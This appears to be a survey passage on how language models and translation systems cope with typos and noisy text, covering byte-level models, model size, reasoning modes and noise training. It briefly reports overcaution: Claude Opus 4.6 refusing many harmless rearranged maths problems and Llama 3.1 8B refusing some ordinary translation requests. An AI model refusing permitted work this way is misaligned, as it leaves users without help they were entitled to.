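### Turning token-based models into byte-level ones

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have tried to convert existing ones. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, did this by distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the output of an existing one (the teacher). Their students have H-Net's structure, but the main network starts out as a copy of the teacher's layers. The training has four steps:

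1. The encoder learns to turn the bytes of each token into the vector that the teacher uses for that token.
2. The encoder and main network learn to match the teacher's predictions of the next token.
3. The router learns to put boundaries where the teacher's tokenizer would.
4. A new decoder replaces the teacher's token output, and the model learns to predict the next byte.

After the third step, the student reads bytes but still writes tokens. The whole process used about 125 billion bytes of text. On eight benchmarks of clean text, the finished students averaged 2.9 points below their teacher for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen.

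The results on noisy text were worse. The table shows accuracy on HellaSwag and its five noisy versions.

| Model | Clean | Noise average | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (teacher) | 73.8 | 54.1 | 59.7 |
| Student that reads bytes and writes tokens | 72.9 | 53.3 | 59.1 |
| Student that reads and writes bytes | 71.2 | 50.6 | 55.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B (teacher) | 73.6 | 58.2 | 68.3 |
| Student that reads bytes and writes tokens | 72.5 | 56.3 | 65.8 |
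| Student that reads and writes bytes | 69.7 | 48.9 | 53.4 |

Both finished byte-level models were less robust than the token-based models they came from. This is strong evidence that reading bytes is not enough to make a model robust.

Bao and colleagues attribute part of the problem to where the students place chunk boundaries. The students had learned to end a chunk just before each space, as the tokenizer does, so they ended a chunk at every letter in spaced capitals and failed to separate words when a space was missing. Training the router on text without spaces raised the Llama student's accuracy on dropped letters from 52.3% to 54.0%, but left its average accuracy on noisy text unchanged. Penalizing boundaries at spaces narrowed the gap between clean and noisy accuracy from 19.6 points to 14.5, mainly because clean accuracy fell to 58.5%.

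They also trained the Llama teacher and students on noisy HellaSwag questions. This raised the average score under noise to 57.2% for the teacher and 59.0% for the student that reads bytes and writes tokens. The student's lead came from upper case and especially from spaced capitals, where it reached 56.1% and the teacher stayed at 46.6%. With dropped letters, the teacher did slightly better, at 59.3% against 58.3%. A fixed vocabulary may therefore limit what a model can learn about text split into single letters, but the teacher still learned to cope with missing letters.

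### Why few models read bytes

BLT and H-Net solve much of the length problem for reading text, because their large networks process chunks about as long as tokens. On clean text, they perform as well as or slightly better than token-based models that use the same amount of computing. But generating text is still slow, because the decoder produces one byte at a time. Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* that each step has to load the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation.

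Three proposed methods let BLT write several bytes per step. In BLT-D, the decoder starts with a block of 4, 8 or 16 blank positions and fills in several at once. In BLT-S, the small decoder drafts bytes beyond the end of the patch, and the full model checks the draft and keeps everything before the first mistake. BLT-DV fills in a block as BLT-D does, then checks it as BLT-S does.

With blocks of 16, BLT-D reduced the estimated memory traffic of a 3-billion-parameter model by 87% to 92%, but its accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 74.3% to 66.9%. BLT-S reduced estimated memory traffic by up to 77% with no loss of quality. The estimates are based on how often each component runs and how many parameters it has, and they assume that the computer serves few users at once. The actual gain in speed could be different.

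Hwang and colleagues estimate that their code trains H-Net up to twice as slowly as a standard model, partly because the amount of computing varies from one text to the next. Pagnoni and colleagues note that existing software is highly optimized for token-based models, so a byte-level model may take longer to do the same amount of calculation.

A developer who already has a good token-based model also has to either train a new model from scratch or convert the existing one and accept lower scores. When Pagnoni and colleagues built a BLT from Llama 3.1, the score fell from 66.3% to 63.7% on a general-knowledge test and from 83.4% to 66.6% on the easy science questions. The conversions by Bao and colleagues lost less, but they started from smaller models.

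It is also unclear whether the newer designs would keep their advantages in much larger models. Hwang and colleagues tested H-Net only up to 1.6 billion parameters and say that larger versions might be harder to train. *Going Deeper With Memories* (Khadangi, 2026) addresses the length problem with a model of about 100 million parameters, which shortens 2,048 bytes to 16 positions while a separate path preserves every byte exactly. The model was compared only with four others that also read bytes, so the results don't show how it would perform against a token-based one.

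## Whether larger models and reasoning models cope better

A larger model can score higher on misspelled text because it scores higher on all text. Whether size makes it more robust depends on how much its score drops between clean and misspelled text, and on whether that drop gets close to zero.

### Model size

Zhao and colleagues compared three model sizes in each of their three families. The table shows the instruction-tuned versions' average scores across tasks and languages at a typo rate of 10%. The points lost are calculated from the score and the relative drop.

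| Model | Score with typos | Relative drop | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B | 21.5 | 9.9% | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4B | 48.5 | 5.7% | 2.9 |
| Gemma 12B | 59.1 | 3.7% | 2.3 |
| OLMo 1B | 16.3 | 9.5% | 1.7 |
| OLMo 7B | 29.2 | 7.9% | 2.5 |
| OLMo 13B | 36.8 | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 27.9 | 5.7% | 1.7 |
| Qwen 4B | 44.5 | 8.2% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 8B | 47.2 | 5.7% | 2.9 |

The largest model in each family scored highest on text with typos. Larger Gemma and OLMo models also lost a smaller share of their scores on clean text, but Qwen's 8B model lost the same share as its 1.7B model, and its 4B model lost more than either. Typos noticeably lowered the scores of all nine models.

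Model size made little difference to the number of points lost to typos. Gemma's 12B model lost about as many points as its 1B model, although the larger model's score on clean text was more than twice as high. However, comparing points lost can make a small model look more robust than it is, because typos can hardly lower its score on tasks where it is already guessing.

Comparing models with equal clean scores avoids both problems. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) includes such a comparison, using correctly spelled text split into unusual tokens. On maths problems in several languages, models with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored 44 to 45 with normal tokens. The unusual tokens lowered the 4B model's score by 21.1% and the 14B model's by 16.2%, so the larger model was more robust.

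Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, found that the smallest Qwen3 model lost much more accuracy than the larger ones. They gave the models school maths problems from GSM8K with every character as a separate token. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 24.0% for the 0.6B model, from 90.9% to 86.4% for the 4B model, and from 95.6% to 93.0% for the 32B model. Llama 3.1 70B lost 5.3 points, about twice as many as the smaller Qwen3-32B, so the model family also matters. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that 18 language models deteriorated at nearly the same rate when noise affected whole words but at different rates when it affected characters, and attributes the difference to their tokenizers.

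Larger models also cope better with typos. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) swapped two neighbouring characters in 10% of the words in GSM8K problems, which lowered accuracy by 28 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. When characters were instead replaced with ones from neighbouring keys, the 8B model lost 18 points and the 70B model lost 1, although the 70B model lost 5 on another sample of 100 questions.

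*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found that heavy typos changed 16.0% of a 0.8B model's answers and 6.0% of a 9B model's. However, these models come from different families, and the answer format also mattered. Typos changed 10.7% of Qwen3.5-4B's answers when it replied with a single token and 14.9% when it replied in JSON.

Instruction tuning doesn't offer the same protection. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, tuned models often lost at least as many points as their base versions at typo rates of 10% and 40%. The researchers suggest this may be because developers tune models mostly on clean prompts. The tuned models also scored higher on clean prompts, so they had more points to lose.

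### How close the loss gets to zero

In 2023, GPT-4 could already read text that most people would struggle with. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) scrambled all the letters in every word of sentences from recent news, which the models were unlikely to have memorized, but left numerals unchanged. For example, "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" became "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". When asked to restore the sentences, GPT-4 reduced their edit distance from the originals by about 95%. The other models came close to GPT-4 only when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place.

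Cao and colleagues also asked questions about the scrambled sentences. To allow for questions that a model could answer without reading the sentence, they replaced the letters with random ones and used that score as a baseline:

performance kept = (scrambled score − baseline) / (original score − baseline).

GPT-4 kept 87.8%. Scrambling every word of the question in maths word problems, while leaving the worked examples intact, lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

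Later models have lost almost no accuracy to noise on some tasks. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words, as in "int er nation al". GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed near their maximum accuracy on GSM8K however many spaces were added, while Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy was lowest at intermediate levels and partly recovered when nearly every letter stood alone.

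On other tasks, typos still lower strong models' scores a lot. Heavy typos cut GPT-5.2's pass rate on checkable instructions by a third. Zhu and colleagues found that, with reasoning switched off, neighbouring-key errors in 10% of words lowered GPT-5.4's average score on four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5%.

### The typos that seemed to help Claude Haiku

The usual effect of size seemed to reverse in a small experiment with Anthropic's Claude models. The experimenters added typos to BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. As the typo rate rose to 16%, which garbled about half the words in their example, accuracy fell by 9% for Opus, the larger model, and rose by 22% for Haiku, the smaller one.

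Haiku's answers got shorter as the typos increased. This counts against the researchers' first suspicion, that garbled text made Haiku put more effort into its answers, much as a difficult font can help students remember what they read. None of the other small models they tested, from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families, improved with typos, and Haiku didn't improve on two other benchmarks.

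Haiku's apparent improvement with more typos came from the grading program. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the program graded only the last one. With more typos, Haiku switched to a single block in about 20% of cases, so the program missed less of its work. When the experimenters graded every block, the improvement disappeared. Changes to the grading alone raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a larger difference than most of the typo effects in this field.

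### How reasoning could help

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many let the user switch these steps on or off. A model can use them to work out what a garbled question says.

Zhuo and colleagues tested a much harsher kind of noise by inserting an invisible character after every visible one, a trick meant to stop people pasting exam questions into a chatbot. Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the altered GSM8K problems with thinking off and 57.5% with it on, compared with about 95% of the clean problems in both modes.

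Even without thinking, the model sometimes began by rewriting the problem without the noise. It solved 93% of the problems it restored correctly, 28% of those it rewrote with mistakes, and 33% of those it didn't rewrite. Problems that are easy to restore may also be easy to solve, which could explain some of the gap. But an instruction to remove the noise raised accuracy to 66.0% without thinking and 72.8% with thinking, so the rewriting itself probably helped.

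Rewriting can also lower accuracy. Zhu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B repair questions with neighbouring-key errors before answering them. This recovered half of the lost accuracy on GSM8K. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, it lowered accuracy from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the questions depended on.

### Conflicting results with thinking on and off

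Hu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 164 GSM8K problems with thinking mode on and off. Thinking raised its accuracy on the unaltered questions from 78.7% to 88.4%. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy dropped with each change to the questions, compared with the unaltered questions in the same mode.

| Change to the question | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Letters replaced at random | 7.3 | no measurable loss |
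| Neighbouring keys | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Fillers added | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Reworded as casual speech | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Reworded as a prepared talk | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Compressed by a dictation tool | 27.0 | 33.5 |

Thinking removed nearly all the damage from wrong letters but almost none from rewording. Chance alone typically moves a score on 164 questions by about 2 points, so the recovery from wrong letters is probably real, but the small improvement with fillers may not be.

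Hu and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that thinking repairs changes that leave the original tokens in place. This fits poorly with their best result, since replacing a letter usually destroys the word's token. A better explanation may be that the model can work out that "pazer" means "paper" from the remaining letters and the surrounding sentence about sheets. A compressed question may no longer contain the facts the model needs, and more thinking can't recover them.

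Zhu and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-5.4. They compared its standard mode, which has no reasoning, with a high reasoning setting on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. One of these, PIQA, tests common sense about physical objects. The table shows the points lost when 10% of the words contained an error.

| Benchmark | Wrong key, standard | Wrong key, thinking | Swap, standard | Swap, thinking |
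|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 (gain) | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

The averages on clean text were almost identical, at 90.8% and 90.5%, so the model did worse with thinking than without it on text with typos. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. They could see only the model's answers, so they couldn't check this.

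Step-by-step reasoning can make a model more accurate on mistyped questions even when it increases the accuracy lost to typos. When Zhu and colleagues asked an older model, GPT-4o, to reason step by step, its accuracy on clean GSM8K problems rose from 42% to 90%. With swapped letters, it rose from 40% to 70%, so the loss from typos grew from 2 points to 20.

### Two broader tests of noise and reasoning

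*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It concludes that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. In the reasoning it examined, models often treated noise as a clue and built an argument around it.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, simulated users gave vague or contradictory instructions, added irrelevant details or changed the subject, and tools failed or returned wrong information. The noise didn't include misspellings. They also tuned it to mislead a strong reference model, giving OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as an example, which may have made the noise harder for reasoning models in general.

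On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, seven models tested with and without thinking showed no clear pattern. With thinking on, three lost a smaller share of their score to noisy users and four lost a larger share, mostly by less than two percentage points.

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rearranged competition maths problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the words, interleaving two problems letter by letter, or writing the text back and forth across a grid. The rearrangements removed no information, and the model was given the rule for any that needed decoding. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% and 53% for two open models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Nemotron-7B.

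Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the altered prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get around its rules. The refusals are weak evidence about whether it could have read the text.

The low losses for GPT-5.4 and Gemini show that a strong reasoning model can decode very strange text when someone explains how to read it. Golikov and colleagues ran no model with its reasoning switched off, so we can't tell whether reasoning was the cause.

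### What could explain the conflict

| Study | Noise | Numbers | Questions or tasks | Thinking on and off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong letters, rewording | Protected from typos | 164 school maths problems | Yes, one model |
| Zhu and colleagues | Wrong or swapped letters in 10% of words | Not protected | 100 from each of four benchmarks | Yes, one model |
| Wang and colleagues | Unclear instructions, faulty tools | Not the focus | Multi-step tasks | Yes, seven models |
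| Golikov and colleagues | Reversible rearrangement | Recoverable | 60 competition problems | No |

Only Hu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues tested typing errors with thinking on and off, so the direct conflict is between those two.

The most important difference on arithmetic is probably how numbers are treated. Zhu and colleagues allowed typos in numerals, which can change the right answer without leaving a visible error. If the original number appeared only once, a model cannot recover it by reasoning. On GSM8K problems that four smaller models had solved in clean form, letter swaps led the models to get 77% wrong when an error hit a numeral and 33% otherwise.

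The relative harm from the two kinds of error suggests the same conclusion. In Hu and colleagues' main tests, which left numbers unchanged, swapped letters reduced performance on GSM8K less than neighbouring-key errors did. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, swaps reduced GSM8K performance more for every model, although they often did less harm on other tasks.

When a typo leaves two plausible readings, the best response may be to ask which one the user meant. *Jais 3* (2026) describes 20,000 training examples of ambiguous misspellings, built to teach an Arabic-centred model to ask for clarification when a guess could mislead, but the final training run did not include them.

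Damaged numbers can explain why thinking failed to remove the loss on arithmetic, but not why GPT-5.4 lost more with thinking on. That result is weak evidence that reasoning makes a model more fragile. Much of the extra loss comes from HellaSwag, and on PIQA thinking halved the loss. Without HellaSwag, the average losses from wrong keys are 10.3 points in standard mode and 12.0 with thinking. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points.

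Hu and colleagues' result also has a weakness. Qwen3-8B without thinking scored only 78.7% on their clean text, whereas Zhuo and colleagues measured 93.2% for the model on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues capped answers at 256 to 512 tokens in their main experiments, which may have cut some short. If typos made the answers longer, some of the apparent benefit of thinking could have come from having more room to finish.

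Reasoning before answering probably helps models with ordinary misspellings when the remaining letters and the context still make the meaning clear. The only direct evidence comes from one small model tested on one type of question.

### Results on newer models

GPT-5.4 is the newest frontier model in these tests of typing errors. Tests of newer models cover related problems, where thinking also has mixed effects. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests models on clean text with tasks that depend on individual characters, such as finding the longest string in a list. When given one worked example, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it.

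Tong and colleagues asked models to find lines missing from legal documents in which many words contained stray spaces. Thinking improved GPT-5.2's results at every level of damage, but in most conditions it didn't help Gemini 3.0 Flash.

*agentic-ger* (2026) tested the newest models in any of these studies, the Qwen3.8 family, on correcting technical terms in speech transcripts. Thinking improved the results of Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B in all four combinations of language and speech recognizer. But Qwen3.8-Max, which was already the best model without thinking, got worse in three of the four. On one set of Chinese transcripts, thinking also increased Gemma4-31B's output from 2.6 million to 38.3 million tokens and made it take nearly 14 times as long.

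## Machine translation and training on noisy text

Translation researchers encountered the problem of noisy text long before most people had used a chatbot. A translation system must handle every word it receives, so a word it can't process often causes a visible error in the output. Google Translate once rendered a German version of the scrambled "Cambridge" message as English that began "After being stubbornly defiant, it is clear to kenie Rlloe". The system copied the last two words without translating them. They are a scrambled "keine Rolle", part of the German for "doesn't matter".

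### How badly early systems failed

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three systems that translated TED talks into English. The first, char2char, read and wrote single characters. The second, Nematus, read subword tokens from byte-pair encoding. The third, charCNN, kept words as units but built each word's vector from its characters.

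For natural noise, they compiled lists of misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history (French), Wikipedia and learners' writing (German), and essays by non-native speakers (Czech). A program replaced every word that had a listed misspelling, which changed 40% to 51% of the words in the test texts. Their synthetic noise changed nearly every word long enough to alter. It swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key, shuffled the inner letters, or shuffled all the letters.

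They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with one written by a person. It calculates the share of the system's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words that also appear in the human version, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. If the human wrote "the museum opens at nine" and the system wrote "the museum opens at ten", the shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and the score is about 67 out of 100. BLEU also penalizes translations that are too short. The measure is crude because the wrong opening time lowers the score by only a third here, and a correct translation in different words could score close to zero.

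The table shows BLEU scores for German.

| System | Clean | Natural errors | Letters swapped | Wrong key | All letters shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 12.7 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Natural errors cut every system's score by more than half. They look less harmful than synthetic errors partly because they affected only 40% of the words. The two systems that took characters as input did better than Nematus on noisy text but still failed badly. Similarly, later byte-level models didn't become robust simply by reading bytes.

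Spell-checking helped in only some languages. Natural errors lowered Google Translate's German score from 38.7 to 18.6, and accepting the first suggestion from Google's spell-checker for each error raised it to 25.0. In Czech, the same procedure lowered the score from 12.3 to 11.2. The checker often listed many possible word forms, and the first was frequently wrong.

### The dispute over synthetic training noise

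Belinkov and Bisk then trained charCNN on noisy text. The next table shows how the German versions scored on clean text and on natural errors.

| Noise in the training text | Clean | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 14.0 |
| Letters swapped | 32.7 | 13.4 |
| Wrong key | 32.9 | 13.9 |
| All letters shuffled | 33.7 | 14.5 |
| Shuffled letters and wrong keys | 32.0 | 15.6 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 34.6 |
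| Shuffled letters, wrong keys and natural errors | 31.3 | 31.6 |

Training on synthetic noise helped the model only with similar synthetic noise. Training on wrong-key typos raised the score on those typos from 6.4 to 33.3 but did not improve it on natural errors. Training only on natural errors solved that problem but lowered the score on clean text by 9 points.

The experiment's design probably contributed to both parts of that last result. The training and test errors came from the same list, which for German had 1,344 words with about 2.5 misspellings each. A model could learn those 3,400 or so spellings as extra vocabulary and still fail on a misspelling it had never seen. The program also replaced every listed word in the training text, so the model rarely, if ever, saw their correct spellings. That would explain much of the loss on clean text.

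To find out why synthetic noise had failed, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. About 34% came from spelling a word as it sounds and 32% from leaving out letters, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren". None of their methods for generating synthetic noise removed letters.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained a model on text with synthetic errors and tested it on natural errors, which it had not seen in training. Each word in the training text had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance each of losing a letter, gaining one, having one replaced at random, or having two neighbouring letters swapped. The researchers generated new errors for each pass through the text.

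| German words misspelled in the test | Trained on clean text | Trained with synthetic noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |

At the highest error rate, the training recovered half of the lost BLEU score in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. The benefit was much smaller at lower error rates. With 2.4% of German words misspelled, the training raised the score by about a fifth of a point, which was less than it lowered the score on clean text.

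They then ran an ablation to see which types of noise mattered, training the German system with each type alone and again with all the types except that one. All scores are for the highest rate of natural errors, where training on clean text scored 12.5 and training on the full mixture scored 23.3.

| Type of noise | Only this type | All types except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
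| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Substitution | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |

Deletion matters most. Removing it from the training noise eliminated about three quarters of the improvement, while removing swaps made almost no difference. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that deletions and insertions shift the remaining letters, which forces the model to recognize letter patterns at unexpected distances. The simpler explanation is that people often omit letters, as the German sample showed.

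This largely settles the dispute in favour of synthetic noise, provided it includes the kinds of error people make. But the two recipes also differed in other ways. Belinkov and Bisk altered nearly every word they could and used one fixed set of errors, while Karpukhin and colleagues left most words intact and kept generating new errors. The ablation didn't vary either choice, so both may account for some of the improvement. Leaving most words intact probably also protected scores on clean text.

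Noise training made little difference on social-media text. On MTNT, a collection of Reddit posts with professional translations, BLEU fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Only about 2% of the English words in MTNT are misspelled, and noise training had barely helped at that rate in the German test either. Many of the other nonstandard forms are abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", which random edits to single letters are unlikely to produce.

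### Whether newer translation models became robust by themselves

By 2024, large models were doing much of the translation work, though developers had never specifically trained them to handle typos. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024) compared four kinds of system: OPUS, NLLB, Tower and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The OPUS models are conventional translators for a single language pair, with 74 to 235 million parameters. NLLB has 3.3 billion parameters and translates between 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model built from Llama 2 and tuned for translation.

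They swapped, dropped or doubled a letter, or replaced one with a neighbouring key, in 10% to 100% of the words. They scored the translations with COMET, a neural network that learned from human ratings to compare meaning as well as wording. For each model and type of error they fitted a straight line,

change in COMET = slope × share of words with an error.

The slope estimates how many points a model would lose if every word had an error. The table shows those losses for English to French.

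| Model | Clean score | Swapped letters | Dropped letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 8.2 |

The scores of OPUS and GPT-3.5 on clean text differ by about one point. If one word in ten has swapped letters, the line predicts a loss of about 7 points for OPUS and less than half a point for GPT-3.5.

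Model size doesn't fully explain this. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters coped almost as well as the larger one, while M2M, another multilingual translator, with 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly as OPUS. Peters and Martins could not identify the cause. They also caution that GPT-3.5's design and training data are unknown, so its results are little help in working out what makes a model robust.

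Robust models can also fail in ways that are harder to notice. As the share of French words with swapped letters rose, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English, although NLLB's translations became much less accurate. A reader who doesn't know French would see no garbled words like "kenie Rlloe" to warn them that a translation was wrong.

The newer models also did better on social media. On MTNT, translating from English to French, GPT-3.5 scored 81.3, Tower 80.7, NLLB 79.2 and OPUS 77.5. But MTNT has no corrected version of the posts, so these scores reflect both the errors and everything else that makes Reddit hard to translate. Peters and Martins therefore used MultiLexNorm, which pairs social-media posts, mostly from Twitter, with versions that people rewrote in standard spelling. It has no human translations, so they rated each translation with a program that needs only the original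 text for comparison. Non-standard spelling lowered the ratings of German translations by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5. In the English posts, 6.9% of the words were non-standard.

Correcting the text before translating it mainly helped the weak models. When at least half the words had synthetic errors, a correction model with 1.2 billion parameters raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points, while correction slightly lowered GPT-3.5's. On MTNT, correction lowered the average score of all four systems by at least a point. With Tower as the translator, the correction model improved 29.2% of the sentences and made 34.5% worse, presumably because it "corrected" names and slang that the translator could already handle.

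### Translating from and into English

The language of the source text matters too. Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo to add typos to FLORES-200, the same set of sentences that Peters and Martins used, and found that the Gemma models handled typos better when translating from English than into it. The typos are always in the source text, so a model translating into English has to handle typos in a language that probably made up less of its training data.

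If that explanation is right, the effect should depend on how much English a model trained on. Peters and Martins' results fit this fairly well. The table shows how many points two of their models would lose if every word had swapped letters.

| Other language | Tower, from English | Tower, into English | NLLB, from English | NLLB, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 19.4 | 28.5 | 22.5 | 18.2 |
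| French | 18.7 | 27.6 | 21.8 | 20.8 |
| Korean | 18.5 | 26.2 | 19.7 | 22.9 |
| Portuguese | 17.4 | 28.8 | 21.0 | 20.3 |

Tower, whose parent model was trained mostly on English, did clearly better when translating from English in all four language pairs. NLLB, which was trained on translations in many languages, did slightly better into English in three of them. But when letters were dropped, Tower lost about the same in both directions for German and French. So translating from English seems to be an advantage only for certain models and errors.

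### Language models as translators of informal text

GPT-4 was nearly as resilient as humans when translating misspelled text, according to a 2024 study that Sperduti and Moreo summarize. More recent tests focus on social media, where it is often unclear what counts as a good translation. For example, a translator could render "niceeee" as the ordinary word for "nice" in the other language or stretch that word too.

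*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compared the instructions given to human translators for four collections of posts. For one collection, translators corrected nearly everything. For another, they corrected grammar and spelling but kept stretched words, abbreviations and unusual capitals. The same output could therefore score well on one collection and badly on another.

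Giving Gemma 2 9B the human translators' instructions raised its COMET score on one French collection by about 9 points. Most of the gain came from keeping usernames at the start of posts, which the model had been leaving out. Wording also affected scores. For the English post "Im lateraly cryign and shakigm rn", Gemma's first French translation said that the writer was crying and shaking right now but omitted "literally", and it scored 82.5. With the instructions, Gemma's translation matched the human one exactly and scored 97.4. The three typos did not prevent Gemma from understanding the post either time.

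Instructions didn't help with words the model couldn't interpret. It translated "stoplé", a French writer's phonetic spelling of "s'il te plaît" (please), as "stopped" with or without instructions. Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate up to 8% of the posts in some collections, often because it classed the content as offensive.

Mainstream tests now include these problems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) describes a yearly translation contest whose texts include social-media posts and automatic transcripts of speech. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) gives an example in which a model translates a formal Chinese sentence into Japanese correctly but loses the slang and tone of an informal version. *CULTURE-CMT* (2026) selects Chinese comments for their slang, abbreviations and dependence on context. Most of what makes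 these texts difficult is correctly typed, so low scores on such tests can't be attributed to typos.

### Training language models to handle noise

Karpukhin and colleagues use noise augmentation, which adds altered text to the training data and keeps the correct answer the same. The model learns only indirectly that "musuem" and "museum" should lead to the same translation, by seeing both paired with it.

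A consistency loss makes that requirement explicit. Training works by reducing a number called the loss. If x is a clean sentence, x′ is the same sentence with errors and y is the correct answer, the loss might be

loss = −log P(y | x) + λ × D(P(· | x), P(· | x′)).

The first term rewards the right answer on clean text. D measures how much the model's predictions for the two versions differ, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Suppose the model gives the right next word a probability of 90% after the clean sentence and 60% after the noisy one, with the rest going to one other word. A common choice for D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. It would be zero if the predictions matched.

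A model can also make its predictions match by getting worse on clean text, so the first term is necessary. Other versions compare hidden states instead of predictions. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 method for multilingual models that combined noisy training data with a contrastive loss. Such a loss generally pulls the representations of matching texts together and pushes those of different texts apart.

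Hu and colleagues tried a light form of such training on Llama 3.1 8B to remove the drop in performance on questions reworded as speech. They had the model answer clean questions, kept its correct answers, and trained it to give the same answers to the reworded questions.

They didn't retrain the whole model. They used LoRA, which freezes each original matrix of parameters W and learns a small correction to it:

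new W = W + BA.

B has only r columns and A only r rows, where r is the rank. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 contains 65,536. A higher rank allows a larger change in what the model does. Such a correction is called an adapter. The table shows accuracy on versions of the questions that the adapter had not trained on.

| Version of the model | Clean | Casual speech | Prepared talk |
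|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.9 | 57.2 | 60.2 |
| High-rank adapter | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| Low-rank adapter | 60.3 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| Low-rank adapter with matched hidden states | 60.2 | 56.5 | 58.2 |

The high-rank adapter closed the 3.7-point gap between clean questions and casual speech, but mostly by lowering the clean score. Scores rose 1.1 points on casual speech but fell 2.9 on clean questions and 1.9 on prepared talks. The low-rank adapter, trained more gently, preserved the clean score but didn't help with speech. Adding a term that pulled the hidden states for reworded questions towards those for clean ones made no real difference.

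Hu and colleagues conclude that light adaptation can't remove the harm, which is a broad conclusion from an experiment that tested a few settings on one model and included no typos. Training on noisy questions did help Bao and colleagues' Llama model, although the training and test questions contained the same kinds of noise. Karpukhin and colleagues left 60% of the words clean, whereas Hu and colleagues paired the target answers with reworded questions. Mixing in more clean questions might have protected their model's score on clean questions.

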